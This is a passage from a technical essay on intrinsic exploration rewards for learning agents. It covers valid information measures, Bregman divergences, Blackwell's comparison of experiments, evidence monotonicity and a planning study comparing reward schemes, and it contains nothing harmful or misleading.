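$$\mathbb{E}\,v(q_A,q) = \mathbb{E}\,V(q_A) - V(q) = C(q) - \mathbb{E}\,C(q_A).$$

If $B$ follows $A$, the two expected values sum to $C(q) - \mathbb{E}\,C(q_{AB})$. The intermediate belief has cancelled, and the order no longer matters.

The other direction starts from a measure $d$ with the three properties and has to find a decision for it. Let $\delta_w$ be the belief that is certain of world $w$, and define

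$$H(q) = \sum_w q(w)\,d(\delta_w,q),$$

the expected reward for learning the whole truth at once. An agent that learns the truth first and then hears a hint $A$ earns $H(q)$ plus nothing. If it hears the hint first, it expects $\mathbb{E}\,d(q_A,q) + \mathbb{E}\,H(q_A)$. Order invariance makes these equal, so $\mathbb{E}\,d(q_A,q) = H(q) - \mathbb{E}\,H(q_A)$. The left side is never negative, which means that $H$ never rises on average, and so $H$ is concave.

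The decision is a forecasting task in which the person reports a probability distribution $a$ and receives $u(a,w) = -d(\delta_w,a)$. The penalty is the amount of news in learning the truth $w$ for someone who believed $a$. Frankel and Kamenica show that the best report under belief $p$ is $p$ itself, and that its expected payoff exceeds that of reporting $q$ by exactly $d(p,q)$, so the measure is the value of news to this forecaster.

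The payoffs in the forecasting task come from $d$ itself, and such a task may never arise in practice. Proving that a reward is valid therefore shows only that it is consistent with some purpose, which may be very different from the purpose the agent will serve.

### Each measure has its own uncertainty

Frankel and Kamenica call a measure of information $d$ and a measure of uncertainty $H$ *coupled* if the expected information from any observation equals the expected fall in uncertainty. A measure of uncertainty is valid if it is the cost of uncertainty in some decision problem. This is true if and only if the measure is concave and equals zero when the agent knows the world. A valid $d$ and a valid $H$ are coupled exactly when they come from the same decision problem. Each valid $d$ is coupled with only one valid $H$, the one defined in the proof above.

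If $H$ is smooth, its partner is the *Bregman divergence*

$$d(p,q) = H(q) - H(p) + \nabla H(q)\cdot(p-q),$$

where $\nabla H(q)$ is the vector of slopes of $H$ at $q$. To picture it, draw the tangent to $H$ at the old belief. The divergence is the height of the tangent above the curve at the new belief, and it can't be negative because a concave curve lies below its tangents. Where $H$ has a corner, several tangents fit, and they correspond to different ways of choosing between equally good actions.

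For entropy, the slope in the direction of world $w$ is $-\log_2 q(w)$ minus a constant. The constant drops out because the entries of $p-q$ sum to zero, so

$$d(p,q) = -\sum_w q\log_2 q + \sum_w p\log_2 p - \sum_w (p-q)\log_2 q = \sum_w p\log_2\frac{p}{q},$$

the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The matching decision pays a forecaster the logarithm of the probability given to the actual world.

For the Brier reward, take $H(q) = 1 - \sum_w q(w)^2$, whose slopes are $-2q(w)$. Then

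$$d(p,q) = \sum_w p^2 - \sum_w q^2 - 2\sum_w q\,(p-q) = \sum_w (p-q)^2.$$

When one witness moves a belief from 0.5 to 0.9, the Brier reward is 0.32, and $1-\sum q^2$ falls by the same amount, from 0.50 to 0.18. Entropy falls by 0.53 bits, which equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old one. A designer who measures uncertainty by entropy but uses the Brier reward has mixed two decision problems.

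Coupling also clarifies how the two quantities called "information gain" are related. Frankel and Kamenica prove that a measure is coupled with $H$ exactly when it has the form $H(q)-H(p)+f(q)\cdot(p-q)$ for some function $f$. Setting $f=0$ gives the realised fall in uncertainty. Setting $f=\nabla H$ gives the Bregman divergence, which for smooth $H$ is the only measure of this form that is never negative.

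Sun and colleagues warned that their rule for adding information already gained to information still to come might fail for other measures. It holds for every valid one. If $r$ is the belief after further evidence, with average $p$, the Bregman formula gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,d(r,q) = d(p,q) + \mathbb{E}\,d(r,p),$$

because the slope term at $p$ averages to zero. An agent can therefore plan with any valid reward in the way Sun and colleagues plan with information gain.

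It also follows that an agent that starts with uncertainty $H(q)$ cannot expect to earn more than $H(q)$ in total reward, however long it explores. Augenblick and Rabin use the quadratic form of this bound to test whether people update rationally. If beliefs move more on average than the initial uncertainty allows, they did not come from Bayes' rule.

Frankel and Kamenica value each piece of news on its own, although pieces of evidence can depend on each other. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that the marginal value of a signal, given another one, is also an expected Bregman divergence, measured from the belief held after the first signal. Suppose the question is whether two fair coins match. Seeing the first coin leaves the belief at one half, so it has no value under any valid measure, and seeing the second coin then has the full value of the answer. *An Instrumental Value for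 Data Production and its Application to Data Pricing* (2024) extends the same three properties to decisions that depend on a context, in order to price data.

A smooth measure $d$ with $d(q,q)=0$ is order-invariant exactly when its second derivative with respect to $p$ does not depend on $q$. In each world's term, this derivative is 2 for the Brier reward and proportional to $1/p(w)$ for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the Hellinger reward it is $\tfrac12\sqrt{q(w)}\,p(w)^{-3/2}$, which depends on the old belief $q$, so no decision problem produces that reward.

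### DeGroot's uncertainty functions

The link between information and decisions goes back to the statistician Morris DeGroot, who generalised Lindley's use of entropy in 1962. As Ginebra recounts, DeGroot measured the information in an experiment by how well someone could decide after seeing its result, and interpreted it as the expected drop in uncertainty from prior to posterior. Feldman, in *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments*, defines an uncertainty function as any non-negative, continuous, concave function of beliefs. Under such a function, one experiment is at least as informative as another if it leaves no more expected uncertainty for any prior. According to QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, requiring this for all concave uncertainty functions gives the standard statistical ordering of experiments, in which adding randomness to the better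 experiment's results can generate those of the worse one.

DeGroot's 1984 article *Changes in Utility as Information* states that every suitably regular convex utility on beliefs arises from some decision problem, and refers to the 1962 paper for the case of finitely many worlds. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) give a short geometric proof. At every point, a convex curve is as high as its highest tangent. Each tangent can represent an action whose payoff in world $w$ is the tangent's height at certainty of $w$. At any belief, the best action is then the tangent that touches the curve there, and its expected payoff is the height of the curve.

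Frankel and Kamenica describe their theorem about uncertainty as a restatement of a known result. They add an analysis of how to value news that has already arrived. DeGroot's difference of uncertainties gives the value of an experiment before anyone runs it, and many formulas for valuing a single result average to that same value. A learning agent receives its reward after each observation, so its designer has to choose one of these formulas.

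### Why no distance between beliefs is valid

A *metric* is a distance in the ordinary sense. It is symmetric, it is zero only between identical points, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The Absolute reward and the Euclidean distance $\sqrt{\sum_w (p(w)-q(w))^2}$ are both metrics on beliefs. Frankel and Kamenica show that no metric is valid.

They derive this from the Bregman formula, but the two witnesses from the previous section give a shorter argument. Under a metric, the rewards for two successive reports always total at least as much as the reward for hearing both at once, by the triangle inequality. When the witnesses disagree, the belief moves away from 0.5 and back, so the two steps earn a positive total, while hearing both reports at once earns nothing. The average reward over all runs is therefore strictly higher when the reports arrive one at a time, which violates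 sequential invariance. Every metric fails in this way, because the argument uses only the definition of a metric.

Squaring the Euclidean distance gives the Brier reward, which is valid. The squared distance is not a metric, because small steps in one direction add up to less than a single large step. A change in belief from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a reward of 0.32 if made directly, but only 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16 if made by way of 0.7. When the belief reverses, the rewards for the steps add up to more than the reward for the direct move, and for a Bayesian agent the two effects cancel on average.

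### Payments that never reward delay

In Frankel and Kamenica's last theorem, a seller discloses information over two periods. In each period the buyer pays $t(p,q)$ for moving the public belief from $q$ to $p$. The payment is never negative, and it is zero if the belief doesn't change. The seller must disclose everything by the end of the second period, but can delay in two ways. One is to plan a less informative observation for the first period and make up the difference in the second. The other is to make the full observation, look at the result, and then withhold it until the second period.

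The theorem states that the seller never gains by delaying disclosure, whether by spreading evidence out or by holding it back, if and only if $t$ is a valid measure of information. If two pieces of evidence are both available in period one, the seller could disclose them together or spread them over the two periods. Spreading them out brings no gain only if the payments for the two steps total no more than the payment for the whole. If one piece arrives in each period, the seller could hold the first back and disclose both in the second. Holding it back brings no gain only if the payment for the whole is no more than the total for the steps. Both conditions can hold for every pair of pieces only if the two amounts are equal in expectation, which is sequential invariance.

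A valid payment thus leaves the seller indifferent about when to disclose evidence. Frankel and Kamenica show that any scheme that favours prompt disclosure of some evidence rewards delay for other evidence. If the payment is the Euclidean distance between the beliefs before and after a disclosure, a seller who has already seen a result can't gain by hiding it, because the path through an intermediate belief is never shorter than the direct one. Before looking, though, the seller can gain by planning to split one informative observation into two weaker ones.

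An exploring agent is in the seller's position when it controls when it learns. It may be able to read a label now, or take a blurred photograph now and read the label later. A valid reward gives it no motive to choose the photograph first. It gives the agent no motive to hurry either, so any preference for speed has to come from somewhere else, such as a charge per step or a discount. Discounting works well with valid rewards. Let $h_t$ be the expected uncertainty after $t$ steps. Collecting terms, the expected discounted return over an endless run is

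$$\mathbb{E}\,G = h_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}h_t,$$

so the agent in effect pays a fee at every step for the uncertainty it still has. Better evidence at an earlier date lowers these fees. With three halving questions and $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is $3 - 0.1\,(2 + 0.9) = 2.71$ bits, as before.

*Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) studies an experimenter that decides after each result whether to run another experiment. The experimenter is rewarded for information gain either once, when it stops, or after each experiment, and weighs this reward against the cost of experimenting. The two schemes have the same expected information reward even when the experimenter chooses when to stop. An exact Bayesian experimenter therefore can't expect more of this reward under one scheme than the other by stopping when its belief happens to be far from the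 prior.

The theorem does not cover an agent that can avoid some evidence altogether, because its seller must eventually disclose everything. The guarantee concerns only the timing of disclosure.

### When information has a price

Economists also study the cost of acquiring information, where the opposite problem can arise. If small pieces are cheap, a buyer may assemble a large piece of information for less than its listed price, so that price means little. Bloedel and Zhong (2025) study costs that prevent this, called *sequential learning-proof* costs. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025) explain in *Modeling information acquisition* that these costs are defined by their robustness to a buyer who optimises how to acquire information over time.

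An earlier draft, which Zhong (2018), in *The Indirect Cost of Information*, marks as preliminary, shows how such costs arise. It starts with an arbitrary direct cost for every experiment. The indirect cost is the lowest expected total over all sequences of experiments that end with the same information. Zhong proves that shopping around cannot lower a cost $K$ if and only if better information never costs less and

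$$K(\text{whole}) \le K(\text{first part}) + \mathbb{E}\,K(\text{rest}).$$

If the inequality holds, a buyer can merge any sequence of purchases, two at a time, without paying more. Otherwise, buying in two steps costs less than buying everything at once.

A reward must be equal for the whole and for the parts combined, while a cost only has to satisfy this inequality. If the reward is larger for the whole, the agent will wait and collect the evidence together. A buyer who faces a lower cost for the whole simply buys the whole, so splitting the purchase can't reduce the cost. For example, the Absolute reward, treated as a cost, is lower for seeing the ace at once than for finding it by halving, so no buyer would split the purchase. The formula is unsuitable as a reward, but it meets both of Zhong's conditions for a cost.

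Zhong also shows that if equality always holds, and better information never costs less, the cost must be the expected fall in some concave function of beliefs. Economists call such costs *uniformly posterior-separable*, and they have the same form as the expected value of a valid measure. Bloedel and colleagues note that all of these costs are sequential learning-proof. Benefits and costs therefore overlap in the additive case, but sequential learning-proof costs need not be additive.

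The difference makes sense because the benefit of evidence depends only on the belief with which someone finally acts, not on the route to that belief, while the cost depends on how the evidence is produced. Li and Liu (2026), in *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling*, study a producer that must fill a large order for one kind of evidence but can only repeat a different, basic experiment, at a fixed price per observation. In each world, the number of observations needed depends on which alternative world is hardest to rule out. Suppose one order needs 10 observations to rule out world B and 4 to rule out world C, while a second order needs 4 for B and 10 for C. Filling the orders separately takes 20 observations, but filling them together takes only 14, because evidence left over from one order serves the other.

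Costs and benefits also differ in how they depend on beliefs. A laboratory charges the same for a blood test whatever the doctor already suspects, but the test is worth less to a doctor who is nearly sure. Zhong finds that if the direct cost does not depend on the buyer's beliefs, optimal buying can turn it into a uniformly posterior-separable cost only when there are just two worlds. Frankel and Kamenica see no reason why measures that reflect the cost of acquiring information should be valid in their sense. Mensch's *Cardinal Representations of Information* (2018) gives conditions, modelled on the axioms of expected utility, under which a single ordering of information can serve as a cost, as the value of a decision and as a reduction in uncertainty. Li and Liu's example of a producer shows that a realistic technology need not meet these conditions.

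### Many valid measures

Every concave function $C$ that is zero at certainty yields a valid reward, so the designer has many to choose from. Frankel and Kamenica show that, with two worlds, every decision problem is equivalent to a collection of two-action problems with different cut-offs, in which the cut-off $r$ has weight $-C''(r)$. Choosing a reward therefore means choosing these weights. Equal weights give the Brier reward, which suits an agent that is equally likely to face any cut-off. Weights of $1/(r(1-r))$ give information gain, so a cut-off of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as a cut-off of 0.5. Information gain therefore suits an agent whose knowledge may serve decisions that depend on very small probabilities, such as whether to evacuate a town.

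The choice also affects how long an agent keeps measuring. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* compares entropy with variance for a noisy measurement of a quantity with a bell-shaped prior. With a prior variance of 1, an instrument with noise variance 0.01 yields 3.33 bits and reduces the variance by 0.990. Cutting the noise variance to 0.0001 yields another 3.3 bits but reduces the variance by only 0.0098 more. An agent rewarded for information gain therefore earns about the same amount for each extra decimal place, while one rewarded for reducing variance soon has little reason to continue.

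The three properties do not single out the logarithm. *On the Structure of Information* treats the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the measure that matches one particular loss, logarithmic loss. A designer who wants to exclude other measures needs a further axiom about how to group the worlds. Ginebra would admit even more measures, and argues that a good measure of the information in an experiment need not be a difference between prior and posterior uncertainty.

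Some valid measures are poor guides for an explorer. A reward that is always zero is valid, since it is the value of information to someone with only one available action. A reward based on a single cut-off can also ignore relevant evidence. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, the agent's belief is 0.9, and it can consult a witness who is right 80% of the time. Even a contrary report only lowers the belief to 0.69, so the agent gets no reward whatever the witness reports, and a small penalty for asking would stop it from doing so. Validity alone does not guarantee a positive expected reward for every observation that might change the belief, but a strictly concave $H$, such as entropy or $1-\sum_w q(w)^2$, does.

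## The view that better evidence must earn more

Evidence monotonicity rules out rewards that can leave an agent with no reason to consult a relevant witness, as the reward based on a single cut-off can. It requires a definition of "better" evidence that doesn't depend on any one decision or reward, which statisticians have had since about 1950.

### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

In statistics, an *experiment* is a set of probability distributions over results, one for each world. Suppose two witnesses report which of two worlds is actual, one right 90% of the time and the other 80%. Randomly reversing the better witness's report with probability 1/8 produces a report that is right with probability $0.9\times\tfrac78+0.1\times\tfrac18=0.8$, exactly matching the worse witness. Statisticians call adding randomness in this way a *garbling*. No garbling of the worse witness's report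 can reproduce the better witness's.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that a garbled experiment is never more useful than the original for any decision. Anyone who has the original results can add the noise and then follow any decision rule based on the garbled results. It is harder to prove the converse, that if one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision, the second must be a garbling of the first. Blackwell proved this for two worlds and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Seymour Sherman and Charles Stein with the proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and extends it to the rest.

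Many pairs of experiments are unranked. Looking at the leftmost of the eight cards is better for someone who will bet on that card, and looking at the rightmost is better for someone who will bet on the other end. In the 1960s Lucien Le Cam replaced the yes-or-no comparison with a number. The *deficiency* of experiment $E$ with respect to a target experiment $T$ is the error that remains when someone imitates $T$ as well as possible using $E$:

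$$\delta(E,T)=\inf_G\,\sup_w\;\tfrac12\sum_z\big|(GE)(z\mid w)-T(z\mid w)\big|.$$

Here $G$ is a *decoder*, a possibly random rule that turns results of $E$ into imitation results of $T$ and does not depend on the world. The half-sum, called the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The formula finds the largest distance over all worlds for each decoder, then takes the smallest of these values over all decoders.

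When the 80% witness stands in for the 90% witness, the deficiency is 0.1. Passing on the report unchanged gives an error of 0.1 in each world, and no decoder can do better. The 80% witness's distributions in the two worlds are 0.6 apart, and decoding can't move them further apart. The 90% witness's are 0.8 apart, so the errors in the two worlds must add up to at least 0.2, which means at least one of them is 0.1 or more.

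*Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (Mariucci, 2016) explains that if losses lie between 0 and 1, someone who has $E$ instead of $T$ can keep the extra expected loss in any decision to at most the deficiency $\delta(E,T)$. A person guessing the world is right 90% of the time with one witness and 80% with the other, so the extra loss here is exactly 0.1. However, deficiency is hard to calculate, and Mariucci notes that explicit values are rare.

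### From experiments to policies

The history that a policy collects in $t$ steps is also the result of an experiment. Write $K_{\pi,t}$ for this experiment. Viteri and colleagues count $\pi$ as at least as good as $\rho$ if, for every length $n$,

$$\inf_{t}\;\delta(K_{\pi,t},K_{\rho,n})=0.$$

So a long enough history from $\pi$ must allow an arbitrarily accurate imitation of any history from $\rho$. The imitated history starts before either policy has acted, so an agent that has destroyed a source of evidence without reading it must still be able to reproduce what the source would have shown.

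The definition that Viteri and colleagues use ignores delay, but other extensions of Blackwell's comparison account for it. *Comparison of Sequential Experiments* (Greenshtein, 1996) compares sequential experiments by the information available at each decision time. *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems* (Renou and Venel, 2024) considers a person who faces the same decision in two periods. One source reveals nothing in the first period and everything in the second. Another gives a report in the first period that is right with probability 7/12 and adds nothing later. If both periods count equally, the late source is better for every decision. But if the early report were right 90% of the time, someone guessing the state of the world would be right 90% of the time with it and 75% of the time with the late source. Under Viteri and colleagues' definition, the late source is strictly better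 in both cases.

A policy is *completely exploring* if it is at least as good as every other policy. If a reward satisfies evidence monotonicity, no policy with the highest return is strictly worse than another available policy. When completely exploring policies are available, they are exactly the policies with the highest return under such a reward.

### The alarm environment

Viteri and colleagues test existing rewards on a machine whose alarm either never rings or rings once, at a time the agent can't predict. The agent's first action permanently sets the machine to one of two modes. *Inspection* reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but then turns the display off, while *play* keeps the display running without revealing this. The display shows a digit that depends on the button the agent presses and a colour that depends on a fair coin, and the agent already knows the rule. In both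 modes the agent observes the alarm at every other step.

Inspection is completely exploring. A decoder can copy the alarm observations from an inspecting agent's history and produce the display's outputs by following the known rule, but it cannot do the reverse. To bound the deficiency of a policy that inspects with probability $s$, take two worlds, one whose alarm stays silent forever and another whose alarm goes off only once the agent has finished collecting. The agent's histories in the two worlds differ only if it inspected, so their distributions are $s$ apart, while the inspection answers are completely different. By the same argument as for the witnesses, the deficiency is at least $(1-s)/2$. Guessing the missing answer with a fair coin achieves this value.

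For rewards that depend on beliefs, the prior gives probability 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, and 1/4, 1/8 and so on to the successive ringing times. The table shows which policies have the highest return.

| Reward | How the rewards are totalled | Policies with the highest return |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-count | First $H$ steps, for any $H\ge 64$ | Only those that never inspect |
| Pseudo-count | Undiscounted total, or long-run average | All policies tie |
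| Surprise | Any discount below 1 | Only those that never inspect |
| Empowerment | Any discount below 1, or long-run average | Only those that never inspect |
| Information gain, Brier | Any discount below 1, or any finite number of steps | Only those that always inspect |
| Information gain, Brier | Undiscounted total | All policies tie |
| Hellinger, Absolute | Any discount below 1, or undiscounted total | Only those that always inspect |

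A *pseudo-count* estimates how often an agent has in effect seen an observation, based on how much a predictor's forecast changes after one more sighting. In the alarm environment, each observation has one of four labels, and a label seen $N$ times before earns $1/\sqrt{N+1}$. After inspection, nearly every observation has the label 0, so the total reward over $H$ steps is at most $2\sqrt H+2$. The live display spreads observations over more labels, and an agent that keeps pressing the same play button earns at least $2\sqrt{2H-4}-4$. For $H=64$ these bounds are 18 and about 18.3, and the gap widens as $H$ grows. Over an infinite horizon, every policy's total reward is infinite and its average reward per step is zero, so neither measure favors the live display.

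The surprise reward is $-\log_2$ of the probability the agent's forecast gave to what it then observed. The agent earns 2 bits on average for the opening observation in either mode, because all four labels are equally likely. After that, it earns 1 bit for each display observation in play mode and nothing for those after inspection. It also earns at least as much on average for alarm observations in play mode, since an agent that skipped inspection is less able to predict them. Making the agent more patient therefore doesn't help. A variant of the reward that penalises the forecast probability itself has the same optimal policies.

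*Empowerment* is the mutual information between an agent's actions and a later observation, and it measures how strongly the actions influence that observation. The running display responds to the buttons, so it provides 1 bit of empowerment, while a dark display provides none. The long-run average empowerment is $(1-s)/2$ bits per step, which is highest when the agent never inspects.

Three other rewards depend on the states an agent visits. Viteri and colleagues study each in a separate small environment where one opening action reveals an unknown bit. Under the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards varied actions and unpredictable transitions, the optimal policies read the bit with probability 1/3. Under a reward for visiting states evenly, the agent never reads it. Under DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), which rewards learning distinguishable skills, the agent reads it at most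 half the time.

These results concern policies that maximise each reward exactly. A learning algorithm may find the inspection button by chance during training, and its training history may contain evidence that its final policy doesn't collect. The results still show that better optimisation would not fix the problem, because the rewards themselves favour the wrong policies. All four belief-based rewards pass this test under any discount below 1, although Hellinger and Absolute fail in an environment that offers a choice between four bits at once and three bits in stages.

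### Convex potentials

Viteri and colleagues prove a general result for finitely many worlds. Let $\Psi$ be a function of beliefs, $\beta_t$ the belief after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ the prior, and define the return as

$$J_\Psi(\pi)=\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb E\,\Psi(\beta_t)-\Psi(\alpha).$$

If the prior gives every world positive probability and $\Psi$ is continuous and strictly convex, then $J_\Psi$ satisfies evidence monotonicity, even if no policy can identify the actual world. $J_\Psi$ is the total information gain when $\Psi$ is negative entropy, and the total Brier reward when $\Psi(p) = \sum_w p(w)^2$.

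The first step of the proof follows Blackwell. A belief based on a garbled result is an average of the beliefs that the original results would have produced, and a convex function's value at an average is never greater than the average of its values. Convexity alone therefore guarantees that better evidence never earns less. This is weaker than requiring better evidence to earn more, since even a reward that is always zero satisfies it.

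Averaging beliefs that clearly differ lowers the expected value of a strictly convex function by a definite amount. If a garbling loses almost no reward, the beliefs it merges must therefore be nearly equal, so Bayes' rule gives a decoder that reconstructs the original results almost perfectly. A strictly better policy must earn more than a worse one, because otherwise the worse policy's history could reproduce the better one's, and the better policy would not be strictly better.

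This decoder is accurate on average over the prior, but comparing policies requires accuracy in every world. The error in a given world is at most the average error divided by that world's prior probability. For example, if the ace is equally likely to be in any of eight positions, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.008 wherever the ace is.

The theorem covers only undiscounted totals. Suppose an agent can either ask one halving question now and then stop, or walk to the dealer and see the ace one step later. Seeing the ace is strictly better evidence, but its discounted reward is $3\gamma$ bits, compared with 1 bit for the question, so an agent with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1/3 asks the question.

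### Infinitely many worlds

The alarm environment has one world for each possible ringing time, and the prior probabilities of these worlds shrink towards zero. No single bound covers all of them, so the last step of the proof fails. Every policy's undiscounted information gain is 2 bits, the entropy of the prior. Inspection yields 1 bit at once, and the alarm observations supply the rest. An agent that skips inspection gains the 2 bits more slowly. After ten silent alarm observations, the agent gives a future alarm a probability of about 0.001, and this falls towards zero as the silence continues. The total Brier reward is also the same for every policy, at 2/3.

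Without inspection, the machine still leaves a deficiency of 1/2, because after any finite silence there are worlds in which the alarm has yet to ring. An agent rewarded for information gain inspects at every discount below 1. It is indifferent only when the total is undiscounted, so optimising for ever more patient agents doesn't give the same answer as optimising the undiscounted total.

Whether this tie is a defect depends on how much the designer trusts the prior. Viteri and colleagues also define a comparison that uses the average error under the prior instead of the error in the worst world. They prove that if one policy is at least as good as another on average and its total information gain is finite, the two policies have equal totals exactly when each can imitate the other on average. By that standard, the agent that skips inspection loses nothing, because its mistakes occur in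 worlds it considers vanishingly unlikely. The standard is too weak for a designer who wants protection in every possible world.

One remedy is to require the set of worlds to be *compact*, meaning that any sequence of worlds has a subsequence whose behaviour over every finite stretch approaches that of a world in the set. The set of alarm worlds isn't compact. As the ringing time grows, these worlds approach one in which inspection indicates an alarm that never comes, and that world isn't in the set. Adding it with positive probability would make inspection earn strictly more, because some uncertainty would then remain even after endless silence, and only inspection could resolve it. Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain satisfies evidence monotonicity when the set is compact, every world has positive probability, and the prior has finite entropy.

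### Compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for *compression progress*, which is how much an improved compressor shortens the description of the agent's stored history. Like other learning-progress bonuses, it gives little reward for watching random static. But Viteri and colleagues construct a case in which an agent can maximise this reward without learning anything about the world.

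The environment has two buttons. On the first press, one button reveals an unknown bit and the other returns a coin flip. After that, the machine repeats the first result forever, whatever the agent does. There are two possible wirings, and the designer fixes the compressor before choosing between them. Averaged over the two values of the unknown bit, a policy produces the same distribution of histories under both wirings, because the first result is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The compressor works only from histories, so the expected reward is also the same. Under one of the wirings, an optimal policy's first press hits the coin-flip button. The policy is still optimal under that wiring, but its deficiency with respect to pressing the other button is 1/2 forever.

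The argument holds even for an ideal compressor that always finds the shortest description. But it shows only that at least one optimal policy is bad, not that all are. It also fails if the designer tells the compressor which button reveals the bit, a case Viteri and colleagues leave open. Information gain avoids the problem because its calculation already includes the wiring, so the revealing button earns 1 bit and the other earns nothing.

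### A score built from simulation errors

To satisfy evidence monotonicity for any set of worlds, Viteri and colleagues build a score from the deficiencies themselves. They list target experiments $T_1,T_2,\dots$, each of which the agent could carry out by acting in the environment for a finite time. The list must contain an arbitrarily close approximation to every such experiment. One infinite list is enough, because an experiment of a given length depends on finitely many action probabilities, and fractions can approximate these. The score is

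$$J_w(\pi)=1-\sum_j w_j\,\ell_j(\pi),\qquad \ell_j(\pi)=\inf_t\,\delta(K_{\pi,t},T_j),$$

with positive weights $w_j$ that sum to 1. A strictly better policy has a smaller error on at least one target and a larger error on none, so its score is strictly higher. In the alarm environment, only policies that always inspect achieve the highest score.

No algorithm can calculate this score for every policy. Suppose one action reveals an unknown bit and another just waits. For any computer program, consider the policy that runs the program a little further at each step, waits while the program is still running, and reveals the bit once it stops. If the program eventually stops, the policy collects the same evidence as one that reveals the bit immediately, so it must get the same score. If the program never stops, the policy gets the same lower score as one that always waits. An algorithm that could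 calculate the score accurately enough could therefore tell whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

The argument applies to every objective, including undiscounted information gain, that never ranks better evidence lower and ranks revealing the bit above waiting forever. Discounting makes the calculation possible in this example because distant steps hardly matter, but a late answer then receives less reward than an early one, even though the evidence is the same. The result doesn't prevent an agent from finding a good policy, since revealing the bit immediately is clearly optimal here.

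### The planning study

Viteri and colleagues also tested finite versions of the score on 22 sets of four or eight worlds. They computed policies from known probabilities, without learning from samples. Each policy took three steps, with two possible actions and two possible observations at each step. One version minimised the average deficiency over all 128 deterministic three-step plans, and another minimised the largest deficiency. They evaluated each policy by its largest deficiency over all 32,768 four-step plans.

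Minimising the average error beat the Brier reward in 18 of the 22 sets, tied in two and lost in two. Minimising the largest error won in 19, tied in one and lost in two. But for each policy chosen by average error, Viteri and colleagues found a competitor that minimised the largest error while earning at least as much Brier reward. The original policies beat these competitors only six times, tied once and lost 15 times.

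The researchers also took one three-step policy from each of six methods and tested whether newly planned policies could reproduce all six histories with an error of at most 0.02. The table shows how many of the 22 sets each method succeeded on.

| Method | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 5 | 8 |
| Brier | 6 | 10 |
| Pseudo-count | 3 | 5 |
| Random actions | 1 | 4 |
| Average simulation error | 4 | 14 |
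| Largest simulation error | 4 | 16 |

The Brier reward did best with four steps, but both simulation scores beat it with five. At a stricter tolerance of 0.01, the Brier reward and average simulation error tied at five steps, with nine sets each.

These tests measure success by simulation error, which favours the simulation scores. An earlier benchmark measured how accurately an agent could answer yes-or-no questions about which of four worlds was actual. On that benchmark, a score built from 16 targets tied with the Brier reward five times, lost to it five times and never beat it, and it failed the criterion the researchers had set in advance. They also designed the presentation and controls of the later study after inspecting its cases. The evidence so far doesn't show that simulation scores are better in practice than simpler belief-based rewards.

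### Unranked policies and hand-picked weights

Evidence monotonicity constrains a reward only where one policy is better than another, and often neither policy is better. Renou and Venel give an example from the statistician Erich Lehmann. One instrument's reading lies within 1/3 of the true value and another's within 1/2, with all readings in the range equally likely. Neither instrument is a garbling of the other, so the two are unranked, even though the first looks clearly better. In the planning study, 84 of 88 pairs of policies chosen by different methods were unranked.

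Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019) show in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* that two unranked experiments can become ranked when each is repeated many times. With two worlds, and apart from borderline cases, this happens exactly when one experiment has higher Rényi divergences of every order in both worlds. Viteri and colleagues go further by allowing unlimited collection time. An agent that can keep questioning the 80% witness will eventually match one that questions the 90% witness, if the errors are independent.

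The lack of a ranking between sources also matters less if the agent can choose a source after learning its task. Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, studies a decision maker who learns the problem first and then picks one source from a set. Suppose there are three possible worlds, and one source reveals whether the first is actual while another reveals whether the third is. Neither source is better for every decision, but being able to choose between them is at least as valuable as getting one at random, whatever the decision.

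The difficulty remains when choices are irreversible and the task is unknown. Viteri and colleagues describe an agent that can read one of two unknown bits, after which every observation is zero. If it reads the first bit with probability $s$, its deficiencies for the two readings are $(1-s)/2$ and $s/2$. Lowering one raises the other, so no policy is better than any other, and evidence monotonicity gives no guidance. If a score weighted only these two readings, the agent would read the bit with the larger weight.

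Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2022), in *Representing preorders with injective monotones*, find the same pattern for partial orders in general. Maximising a strictly increasing score yields an option that no other beats, but it may miss other unbeaten options, so choosing the score largely amounts to choosing among them. The weights in $J_w$ are a further problem, because infinitely many positive weights can sum to 1 only if they shrink towards zero. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, failing completely on the thirtieth target lowers the score by less than a billionth of a point. An agent could therefore miss that evidence entirely and still come very close to the highest score.

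Any numerical reward has to settle these unranked cases, and information gain uses the prior to do so. If the agent is already nearly sure of the first bit, information gain leads it to read the second. The simulation score doesn't use the prior, so it leads the agent to the second bit only if the designer has given it more weight.

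## The view that a bonus is only an aid to learning a task

Engineers who train robots or game-playing programs usually need an agent to learn a specific task, such as finding the exit of a maze, rather than to know as much as possible. They judge a bonus by whether the agent learns the task. On this view, inconsistencies in how a bonus adds up or ranks evidence matter little as long as they don't harm the finished policy.

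A bonus can do harm because it changes the problem the agent is solving. Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from the best one for the task. They want bonuses that are large early in training and fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings, and they prove that information gain fades in this way. Other researchers set a stricter requirement, that the bonus leave the best policy unchanged even while the agent is receiving it.

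### The cycling agent

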